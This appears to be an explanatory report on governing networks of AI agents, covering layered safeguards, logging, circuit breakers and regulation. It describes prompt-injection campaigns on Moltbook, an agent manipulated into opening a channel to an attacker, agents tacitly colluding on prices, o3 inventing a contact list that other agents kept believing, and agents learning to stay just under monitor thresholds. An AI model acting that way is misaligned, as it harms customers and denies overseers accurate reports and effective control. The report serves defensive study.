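# Combining regulation with technical monitoring in networks of AI agents

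## What is a network of AI agents, and what layers would govern it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal with limited human direction. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observes the result and repeats. Two or more agents that can affect what the others know or do form a network of agents, also called a multi-agent system. The organisation that builds a model or an agent is its developer, and the organisation or person that puts it to work is its deployer. Companies are deploying agents quickly, and some of those agents have begun to interact with software and agents that other companies run. These interactions can cause harm even when no single agent is defective, so proposals for governing such networks combine safety requirements for each agent with technical monitoring of the whole network and regulation.

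### From one agent to a network

A chatbot produces an answer and waits for the next question, whereas an agent works in a repeated cycle, checking what its last action did and trying something else if needed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model that generates the plan. The harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold adds features such as memory and access to particular services. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" and "negotiate" for output that would count as planning or negotiating if a person had produced it, without implying intention.

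A link between agents can be any channel through which one affects another, such as a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. Two scheduling agents that write to the same calendar form a network, even if neither sends the other a message. One design can run as many copies, and each running copy counts as a separate agent.

For example, a furniture maker might use an agent to watch stock levels and order timber. A timber yard's agent quotes prices and books deliveries, and a payment company's agent releases money once an order meets certain conditions. The furniture maker's agent asks for a quote, accepts it and marks the order "authorised". At the furniture maker, that word means the order fits the budget and awaits a manager's signature, but the payment company's agent treats it as an instruction to pay. It releases the money before anyone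 has signed, although each firm's log shows that its agent followed the firm's rules correctly.

The example is invented, but Reid and colleagues describe the same fault: a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two companies, even when both use the same form. They add that a firm cannot reverse a commitment by itself once the commitment has reached another company. The parts of the example already exist. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, although people still answer for the suppliers. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

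### Who governs the agents

The options for responding to the mistaken payment depend on who has authority over the three agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance shared by any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If the furniture maker owned the timber yard and handled its own payments, it could redefine the field, read all the logs together and stop all the agents at once. This wouldn't guarantee safety, since errors could still pass from agent to agent, but the company could apply every remedy itself.

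In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a marketplace operator. The rules could define "authorised", and the operator's system could reject orders that leave the term undefined. Each firm can still inspect the inner workings of only its own agent. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because a common international framework covers both ends.

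In open environments, no one governs the whole network. The furniture maker's agent might search the web for cheaper timber and find a seller's agent that nobody vouches for. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), the Australian government's summary of the research, describes a similar case in which an agent seeking the best price on materials meets a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious and cannot verify who is behind it. The advice for this setting is to treat every counterparty as untrustworthy and to limit what one's own agent can reach.

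Reid and colleagues' own examples suggest that customers sometimes decide whether an organisation enters the harder settings, although they describe this as the organisation's decision. A company may build a service agent for human customers and find that some of them now send their own agents. The system that looked like singular governance then contains an agent the company does not control.

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that deliberately connected agents were rare in industry. Organisations had several agents but were not building systems that connected agents across business functions. The main exceptions were coding tools that start helper agents for parts of a task, and office assistants that come into contact through shared documents and calendars. Public-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted forms, and often only one agent was active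 at a time.

That finding comes from conversations with a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, in a market that changes by the month. Two surveys are consistent with it. *Governance lags agentic AI adoption in the UK, says Salesforce*, in Computer Weekly, describes a late-2025 Salesforce survey of 1,050 IT professionals. Their organisations had 12 agents on average, but in the UK and Ireland half of the agents operated in isolation. Salesforce sells products for connecting agents, so it has a reason to stress that isolation. According to Inc. Russia, about 15% of 501 executives in a Deloitte survey reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Neither survey measured interactions between different companies' agents, which are the hardest to govern.

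### Four layers of defence

The fullest proposal for governing large networks is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. It proposes four layers of safeguards, which are market design, baseline agent safety, monitoring and oversight, and regulatory mechanisms. This approach is known as defence in depth, the practice of using several different safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to suffice, and they rely on the layers failing for largely separate reasons.

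Market design sets the terms on which agents deal with one another. In the proposed design, agents would trade services inside a controlled digital marketplace. Each agent would carry a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner and post a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks. Circuit breakers would guard against runaway chains of events by slowing or halting activity when a risk measure crosses a preset threshold. Prices would also discourage harmful behavior. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicate entries, making it slower and less accurate for everyone else, would pay a higher fee for each entry.

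Baseline agent safety covers the minimum properties that each agent must have to enter the market and stay in it. An agent must resist manipulation by other agents, run inside its own restricted environment and stop reliably on command. Stopping it must also stop any work it has handed to other agents. Agents would need a certificate showing that they have these properties, and periodic recertification as tests improve.

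The monitoring and oversight layer uses the records that the marketplace generates. Software tracks signs of risk across the network, trained people investigate and have the power to intervene, and forensic tools reconstruct the chain of events after a failure. This layer is meant for harms that nobody foresaw when writing the market's rules.

Regulatory mechanisms lie outside the marketplace's code. They include legal liability for harm that agents cause collectively, common standards, insurance priced according to risk, limits on how much computing power or market power one group of agents may gather, and coordination between countries. The regulatory layer is also meant to address capture, the risk that whoever controls the central identity register or the circuit breakers could misuse them.

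In the timber purchase, market rules could require the money to stay in escrow until both sides confirmed delivery, and the baseline would guarantee that the payment agent stopped when told to. Monitoring might detect a run of payments made before signatures. It still takes a contract, and a court or regulator to enforce it, to settle who bears the loss if the timber yard has already spent the money and refuses to return it.

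### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues designed these layers for the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and they define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI would arrive as a single model from a single developer, who could test it before release. In their example of a group producing a financial report, one agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent assembles the result. If agents divided work this way across enough fields, the group might do general work that no member could do alone.

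The economic argument is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will combine cheaper, specialized models. The safety worry is that a network might cross the threshold without anyone noticing. A laboratory can evaluate one model, but a network that gains members and connections every day may not cross the threshold at a clear moment, and may have no developer responsible for the whole.

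*Position* (2026), a paper by other authors, also treats systems of agents as a foreseeable route to AGI, and argues from theory that networks which route tasks to specialists can learn more efficiently than one all-purpose model. Such arguments don't establish which route would reach AGI sooner. The DeepMind paper also bases its case partly on the weakness of individual agents, citing software tasks of under three hours as the limit for most models. That figure is out of date, and the more a single agent can do, the less a patchwork of agents is needed to explain how general ability might arise. The case for the layers still holds, because agents can collude, fail to coordinate or pass on one another's errors at any level of ability. The framework is also meant for networks of AGI-level agents.

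The paper presents the framework as a proposal for large future networks, not a description of an existing system. The framework also assumes that someone designs the market. In their earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expected the opposite by default. They expected an agent economy to arise by accident and mix freely with the human one, because no single actor can decide to keep the two apart. In the Australian study's terms, the market-design layer fits federated governance, where an operator can refuse entry. It would be much harder to apply in open environments.

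The DeepMind paper makes the more hopeful claim that a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can regulate visible transactions without deciphering the inside of a neural network. This is plausible where one operator sees all the transactions, but they are hardly visible when each firm's logs cover only its own activity, as in the timber purchase.

### What an outside authority could do

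Engineers can build rules and penalties into the network itself. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) extends the DeepMind proposal with a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. The aim is to make compliance the most rewarding option for an agent. A regulatory mechanism, by contrast, is a duty, permission or sanction backed by an authority outside the network. Four such mechanisms recur in the proposals.

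A licence is permission that an authority can refuse or withdraw. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare licensing agents to licensing professionals. An agent might need specialised training before it may work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and might have to stay on approved platforms where others can monitor it.

Registration only records who is responsible for what. Firms register with a state so that they can sue and be sued, and Hadfield and Koh point out that agents have no equivalent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal for tiered registration by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. The basic tier would give an agent a unique identifier, and the next would add its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy. The European Union already requires registration, but only for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems.

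An incident report is a notice to an authority or an affected party that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Reports of near misses matter because public databases mostly contain failures that made the news.

In an audit, someone independent of the operator checks systems and records against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI developers, includes secure access to non-public information in its definition of an audit. It observed in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information. An auditor of the timber purchase would need secure access to non-public information at three companies.

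All four instruments take time and money, and each depends on technical records. Outside authority might help where engineering falls short. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify gaps that no deployer can close alone, including some that voluntary coalitions may not be able to close either. For example, the cryptographic standards for identifying agents are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Closing this gap may not require compulsion, since Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, largely solved a similar problem for the encrypted web. Reid and colleagues suggest a standards body with government funding for the job, but none has taken it on.

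Other gaps look harder to close by voluntary effort. Firms that discover failures internally have reputational reasons to keep quiet about them. No single operator can halt a failure spreading through infrastructure that many companies share, because the halt has to work across several platforms at once. No standards body has brought the operators together to arrange such a halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator that triggered one would have for the interruption. When harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, the injured party may be unable to identify a decisive contributor from whom to recover the loss, even with a complete log.

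## What does making each agent safe achieve, and where does it stop?

Baseline agent safety is the most familiar of the four layers because it adapts methods developed for single AI models. Tomašev and colleagues list six requirements, each removing some of the ways one agent can cause harm. A certificate would be based on tests of that agent, so its value depends on how much those tests show about how the agent behaves among other agents.

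### The six requirements

An agent is adversarially robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when someone gives it inputs designed to make it fail, or when its surroundings change suddenly. In the timber purchase, a robust agent would not place an order a thousand times too large because of a doctored product listing. A certificate could show how often the agent withstood a set of known attacks, but not how it would handle new ones. It would also have to state a rate instead of a simple pass, because an agent can behave differently each time it starts the same task (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Component Testing*).

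An agent is interruptible if an authorised overseer can stop a single action or the whole run, which limits how long a fault can do damage. Stopping an agent is harder once it has delegated work. If the furniture maker's agent has started three helpers to order supplies and an operator stops only the parent, the helpers may go on ordering. Reid and colleagues suggest that a shutdown should pass down to every helper, that helpers should expire after a set time, and that platforms should cap how many run at once. A firm could test all of this on its own systems, but it couldn't confirm that way that another firm's agent will drop a job it has already accepted.

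Containment puts each agent in a sandbox, which limits the files, services and networks it can reach. A certificate could list the permitted connections and record that the agent failed to open any others during testing. The list goes out of date if the agent can gain connections while it runs. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs manipulated an agent into opening a new chat channel to an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues concede that strict containment may be unachievable for an individual agent. A trading agent must also be able to send messages and place orders, and it can do harm through those permitted channels.

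Alignment means training an agent to act on its users' intentions and on broader values, usually by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that follow written principles. It addresses harm from an agent that works properly but pursues the wrong goal. A certificate could report conduct across many test situations, but most alignment training involves one agent and one human user. Reid and colleagues describe models that struggle to keep one client's information from another. They cite Mireshghallah and colleagues, who measured privacy leaks of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings between several parties, even when explicitly told to protect privacy. Alignment also leaves open whose intentions count, since a sales agent can serve its owner faithfully and still overcharge everyone else.

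Interpretability methods examine a model's internal workings, or the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can help an overseer catch a bad plan early. A certificate might show that an agent's written reasoning matched its behaviour in tests, but this wouldn't establish that the behaviour was harmless. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied nine language models that set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers. The model whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that reading the agents' reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

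The sixth requirement is defence against malicious prompts, instructions that an attacker places in a message or document for an agent to follow. Many defences use a separate model to screen incoming text, and a certificate for one of these could only give a detection rate. A research system called CaMeL instead uses a separate program to control where data may go, which blocks forbidden transfers even if an attacker has taken over the model. This could support a guarantee, but only against transfers that someone thought to forbid.

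These certificates describe an agent as it was on the day of the test. Memory, software updates and new working routines can change its behaviour afterwards. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agentic systems and found 105 that mainly concerned behaviour, but only 14 that mainly concerned whether results stay valid over time. These counts measure the attention each subject gets, not the quality of the work.

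### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Even perfect certificates for each agent would not guarantee that the agents are safe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can jointly reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. For example, suppose one agent can read a company's salary records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can post to the public website but can't read the records. Together they can publish the salaries if the first agent passes a file of them to the second.

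*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents that exchange messages. It constructs unsafe pairs of agents in which each agent is safe on every input when it runs alone. It treats the pair as one bigger agent, whose safety is a separate question. These proofs show that passing individual tests doesn't guarantee a safe network, but not how often networks of certified agents fail.

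An invented example shows how such a failure could happen in ordinary business. Twelve furniture makers each keep $1 million with the same payment company, which holds $3.6 million in cash and has invested the rest. Each furniture maker's agent may withdraw up to 40% of its balance after a credible warning, and each has passed a test of whether it stays within that limit. One morning, a false report says that the payment company is in trouble. Each agent withdraws $400,000, the most it is allowed. The withdrawals total $4.8 million, so the payment company runs out of cash.

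Every agent obeyed its limit, and each withdrawal was prudent for the firm that made it. The danger comes from the agents acting together, because the company can pay nine withdrawals in full but not ten. If each agent had a one-in-ten chance of withdrawing on a given day, independently of the others, ten or more would withdraw on the same day about once in 180 million days. If all twelve always reacted alike, they would all withdraw on one day in ten.

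### Misunderstandings between firms

In the timber purchase, two firms' agents gave the word "authorised" different meanings. Each would pass its own firm's test, because the test would use that firm's meaning. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification.

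Structured forms solve part of the problem. If a booking agent receives a request for a flight without a departure city, it may assume that the traveller is leaving from head office. An empty departure field on a form gives it a reason to ask. When agents from different firms exchange forms, the firms would also have to agree on what each field means and test their agents together.

One agent's mistake can also become a shared belief that persists after people correct it. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. According to Reid and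 colleagues, the group included models from different companies, so using a variety of models was not enough on its own to stop the error.

### Malicious instructions that spread

Moltbook, a social media platform for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. In the first 72 hours, researchers at the Norwegian laboratory Simula counted 506 attempts to plant malicious instructions for other agents to read. These attempts made up about 2.2% of the 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments that Simula used for its *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

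The count is also weak evidence that agents turn on each other unprompted, because one actor produced 86% of the manipulative content. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, one of the researchers says people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave that way. The count does show how easily a few people can put harmful instructions in front of many agents.

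*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts recorded over nine days on the same platform. Of the attacks it identified, 31.9% were social engineering, which works by deception and persuasion, and 3.7% were prompt injection, the type Simula counted. A certificate that covered only prompt injection would therefore have missed many of these attacks.

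An agent that obeys a malicious instruction may pass it on, so how the agents are connected matters as much as how well each one resists. Suppose certified agents reject 98% of malicious messages, and each compromised agent writes to 100 others. Each one then compromises two more on average, and the infection grows. If each wrote to only 20 others, it would compromise 0.4 on average, and the infection would die out. Raising the rejection rate to 99.5% would also end the infection, even with 100 contacts. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that agents are compromised independently, which is doubtful when many are copies of one model.

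### Correlated decisions

Companies often build agents on the same few models, so a blind spot in one model can appear in thousands of agents at once. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that such agents may converge on similar strategies even if the firms don't collaborate. The paper also claims that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. That is too strong, because bank runs can happen without anyone planning them, though people do differ from each other more than copies of one program do.

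Adding more agents doesn't remove the risk. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate each agent's trading into a response to the gap between price and true value, and a residual that reflects everything else. For N agents, the variance of the average residual is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's residual, and ρ is the average correlation between the residuals of two agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. In an experiment with seven models and 64 trading scenarios, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010. By the formula, averaging eight models lowers the variance to about 0.011, compared with about 0.003 if the models were independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) also derives a floor of this kind for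 agents that share one underlying model.

Using several suppliers may help less than expected. Ross and colleagues found that the correlation between two models rose with their general ability, and that having the same provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Reid and colleagues cite a broader comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

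Correlation between agents is useful when the information they share is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who acted at random with language-model agents, and prices followed the true value more closely. They then showed every agent the same misleading commentary, with a claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on the lower figure. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Part of this effect may have come from agents obeying the instruction, and better defences in each agent might reduce that part.

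### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without discussing them if each expects the other to match any price cut, because neither then gains by cutting. Economists call this tacit collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents set prices repeatedly and saw their own sales and profits, but not the formula for customer demand. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and "short-term" agents considered only immediate profit.

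| Sellers in the experiment | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-term agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient and one short-term agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The same patient agent sets very different prices depending on its rivals, so testing it against one partner is weak evidence of how it will price in another market. The effect also nearly vanished with five sellers. Petrol stations provide evidence from outside the laboratory, although their pricing software did not use language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that margins in German local markets with two competing firms rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

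Baseline measures can help here too. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But the seller profits from the high price its customers pay, so it has little reason to add such an instruction voluntarily.

### A simulated lender that passes every local check

The study that most directly addresses the gap between individual and collective compliance is *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. It examines whether a lender that uses many automated components to decide on credit can discriminate overall while every component follows its rules. The evidence is entirely simulated. The components are simple mathematical decision rules, not language models, and the study doesn't describe systems that Santander uses.

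The simulation has 200 components and two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has "thin files" (short credit histories), so the estimates of its creditworthiness are noisier, with noise of 0.65 compared with 0.30 for the other group. Each component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and approves the applicant if the result is above a threshold. The penalty starts at about 0.3 times the noise, which lowers the score by about 0.20 for thin-file applicants and 0.09 for the others. All the components then adjust their penalties in response to a shared signal about losses on the loan portfolio.

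The local check tests whether a component gives the same decision to two applicants with the same final score. Every component passed every time, but the difference between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 steps, averaged across 20 runs. The researchers chose 5 points as the acceptable limit for the simulation, and it is not a legal threshold.

They then added a control that measured the approval gap across all the components. When the gap exceeded the limit, the control reduced the authority of the top tenth of components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points. The control received perfect, immediate measurements of the gap, whereas a real lender would face delays and might not know which group each applicant belonged to. The simulation also leaves out the intervention's cost to the business.

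A second simulation compared how early two monitors warned of a violation. One watched only for prohibited actions, while the other compared the whole pattern of behaviour with what the institution expected. The broader monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps, against 12 for the narrower one. By design, behaviour in the scenario shifted among permitted actions first, which favours the broader monitor.

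The credit result shows the danger of a badly chosen test more clearly than a danger of networks. The local check compares final scores, but the unfairness enters when the component calculates those scores. Under the study's formula, a single component would approve the two groups at different rates. Checking each component's approval rates by group could have revealed the problem without examining the other 199. The network matters because the shared signal pushes all the components in the same direction, so they have no differences that could offset one another. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the result as an illustration of shared signals and unequal measurement quality, not a general proof about interacting agents.

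### How much of the effort should baseline safety get?

Baseline safety arguably deserves most of the effort, because few firms yet connect agents by design and many failures still begin with one agent's mistake. Much of the evidence supports this. The AI Village search began with one invented list, and the instructions on Moltbook can do harm only if an agent obeys them. Reid and colleagues say that many of the failures they examine spread or amplify single-agent failures. They cite Barrak's study of a chain of agents that planned, executed and checked a task. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Improving the planner may therefore do more good than adding another checker.

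The argument is weaker for pricing and correlated decisions, where harm can occur without any agent malfunctioning. Better agents could make these problems worse, since Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike. Current experience may also understate collective failures, because each firm's logs cover only its own agents and a general rise in prices might never appear in anyone's records as a failure.

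For a firm with a few isolated agents, baseline safety is still the best place to spend first. But once its agents trade with other firms' agents, set prices in competition with them, or act on the same information as thousands of similar agents, more testing of each agent alone will miss some of the most important risks.

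## What can technical monitoring see, and what does it miss?

Technical monitoring observes agents while they work, so it can detect harms that no test of a single agent would show. It works best inside one firm, which can read all of its own records, and is much harder when the agents belong to several firms.

### What goes into a log

An agent's log records, in order, what the agent received, did and passed on. Tomašev and colleagues propose standard logs that hold prompts, tool calls and the state of the agent's surroundings as well as its final output. Reid and colleagues add handoffs, the points where one agent passes work to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also keep the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

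In the timber purchase, the payment company's log might have four entries: the agent receives an order marked "authorised", checks the balance, releases the money, and sends a receipt. An investigator with only a log of final outputs would see the payment but no reason for it.

The log should also record changes to shared files. In the AI Village, the belief in a non-existent contact list spread through an empty file. Reid and colleagues suggest that a tag showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list.

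Logs are easier to compare if everyone uses the same format. One candidate is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a specification from an open-source project for recording how software runs. It has separate record types for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool, though its status is still "Development". The company TinyFish points out in a commentary that the format's identity fields show which software ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits.

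In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably met three requirements: every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards.

### Tamper-evident records

After a loss, someone may want to change the log. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a simple chain, the fingerprint of entry *i* is:

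hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the entry's content, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes "authorised" to "signed by manager" in the payment company's first entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the second entry, and a checking program finds the mismatch.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a log of this kind for agents that work across organisations. Each entry records the agent, the model, the time and the tool, and the organisation signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Unless someone has stolen the key, the signature makes it hard to deny an action that appears in the log. Other parts of the design, not the log, block actions.

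A hash chain protects a log less well against tampering by the firm that keeps it, because that firm also holds the key. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service, which would give investigators a reference point that the firm doesn't control.

The chain also can't show that the log is complete. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) has to assume that every lasting action enters the record. Its design supports this assumption by giving only one component the credentials needed to change anything. An action that bypasses that component doesn't break the chain, so the chain can't reveal it.

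Processing time and storage are unlikely to be the main obstacles to monitoring. Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of a batch of simultaneous tasks. A record of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes, so a million such records would fit in roughly 1.1 gigabytes. These are early results from one machine, and the researchers work for the company that built the prototype.

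### One trace from several firms

To reconstruct the timber purchase, an investigator needs records from the furniture maker, the timber yard and the payment company. Reid and colleagues describe how the firms could link those records. The firms would share a way of identifying agents and the firms behind them, and each would sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the firm to its account of events, but it doesn't prove that an action took place.

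The firms may be unwilling to exchange raw logs, which can contain customer data and commercial secrets. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes that they exchange signed pointers and summaries instead. The payment company could send the furniture maker a summary of the payment and a reference to the full entry. If a dispute followed, an investigator would know which entry to request.

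*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping records coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. That works for a marketplace or a single project, but three firms whose agents simply trade with one another may have no such operator.

Even a complete trace may not settle attribution, which means identifying the agents whose actions produced an outcome and the people or firms behind them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways attribution can fail: records may be missing, the decisive step may be hard to identify in a full record, or there may be no decisive step. The timber purchase has the second problem, because the trace would show two reasonable readings of "authorised" but not whose reading should prevail. The run on the payment company has the third, because the tenth withdrawal,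 which the company couldn't pay, differed from the first nine only in its timing.

### Risk indicators and interaction graphs

Monitoring software turns these records into measures of risk. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for rapid increases in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of computing power or other resources, and agents creating new tools at a faster rate. Each measure needs a baseline, because a tenfold rise in orders might be a runaway loop between two purchasing agents or the first day of a sale.

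Another method is to draw the network as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each message or payment. The graph can reveal payments that travel in a circle, or an agent that many others depend on. Tomašev and colleagues also want to use the graph to detect general ability emerging in a group. The warning sign would be a cluster of agents becoming tightly and stably connected while the network's problem-solving improves sharply.

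The graph is only as reliable as the information about who owns each agent. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who linked the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Agents that appear independent may therefore belong to the same person.

A graph of which agents contact each other misses some of the most important connections. The twelve furniture makers' agents never contacted one another, so each would have a single line to the payment company, and nothing would show that they were all about to react to the same false report. Sellers that keep prices high without discussing them also leave no messages to find. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for synchronised price moves instead, but prices also move together when everyone's costs rise, so such a pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove collusion.

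### From rate limits to a full halt

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels. The mildest responses raise transaction fees or limit how many requests particular agents can make, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity across the market. A halt would also send the case to investigators, and full activity would resume only after they had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

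In the invented run on the payment company, a circuit breaker might allow three full withdrawals of $400,000 in an hour and then cap each later one at $100,000. The first three firms would take $1.2 million and the other nine $900,000. The company would still have $1.5 million of its $3.6 million, and its staff would have time to deny the rumour. A second trigger could halt all withdrawals if cash fell below $1 million.

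The withdrawals trigger the circuit breaker whether or not the report is true. If the payment company really were failing, the rule would let three firms recover $400,000 each while nine firms had most of their money stuck. Somebody has to decide in advance who should bear that risk, and engineers have no special authority to do so.

Reid and colleagues suggest a gentler option: clearance periods, during which either side can still cancel a deal its agent has made. In the timber purchase, a one-day delay would have given the manager time to notice that the payment had no signature, but it would also have slowed every correct payment by a day.

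### Nine real alerts among a thousand

When harms are rare, even an accurate monitor can give reviewers mostly false alerts. Suppose a network has a million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day and 9 correct ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions per day | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |
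| Alerts per day | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the day's alerts need 84 hours of work. That is a full day for eleven people, each of whom would see fewer than one real case on average.

Reid and colleagues describe how human reviewers come to trust the automated system too much, approve by reflex after many requests, and gradually lose the skill to judge the work themselves. They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more people. They also suggest planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

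Better detection hardly changes the ratio of real to false alerts. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful interactions would still produce about 1,000 false alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help far more, because about 1 alert in 12 would then be real.

A second automated check could shorten the queue further. If it forwarded 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 18 alerts a day, 8 of them real. The second check would also miss roughly one more harm a day. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same AI model.

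All of this assumes that each interaction is harmful or harmless by itself. In the run on the payment company, every withdrawal was within the rules, so a monitor that judged withdrawals one at a time would have had no violation to detect.

### Why the monitor's view is partial

A firm sees the messages and payments that a counterparty's agent sends, but not the agent's instructions, its memory or the model it runs on. The timber yard can't tell whether an unusually low offer comes from a cautious buyer, a faulty agent or a compromised one. Each firm's logs also cover only its own systems unless the firms have agreed to combine them.

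Even a firm's ability to monitor its own agents may be getting worse. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Reid and colleagues consider this one of the best tools available. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning could reveal about potential misbehaviour. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training rewards, since agents might otherwise learn to look harmless without being so.

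Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold they can learn. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The researchers recommend changing the measures and keeping the triggers secret, as financial auditors do. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest firm to contest a mistaken halt, so an independent party would need to know the rules and check how the operator applies them.

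### When a warning changes nothing

A monitor can work perfectly and still prevent nothing if its owner doesn't act. Sometimes the owner profits from the harm, as a retailer does when its pricing agent keeps prices high. For this reason, Reid and colleagues argue that a marketplace's rules must require every participant to monitor for collusion.

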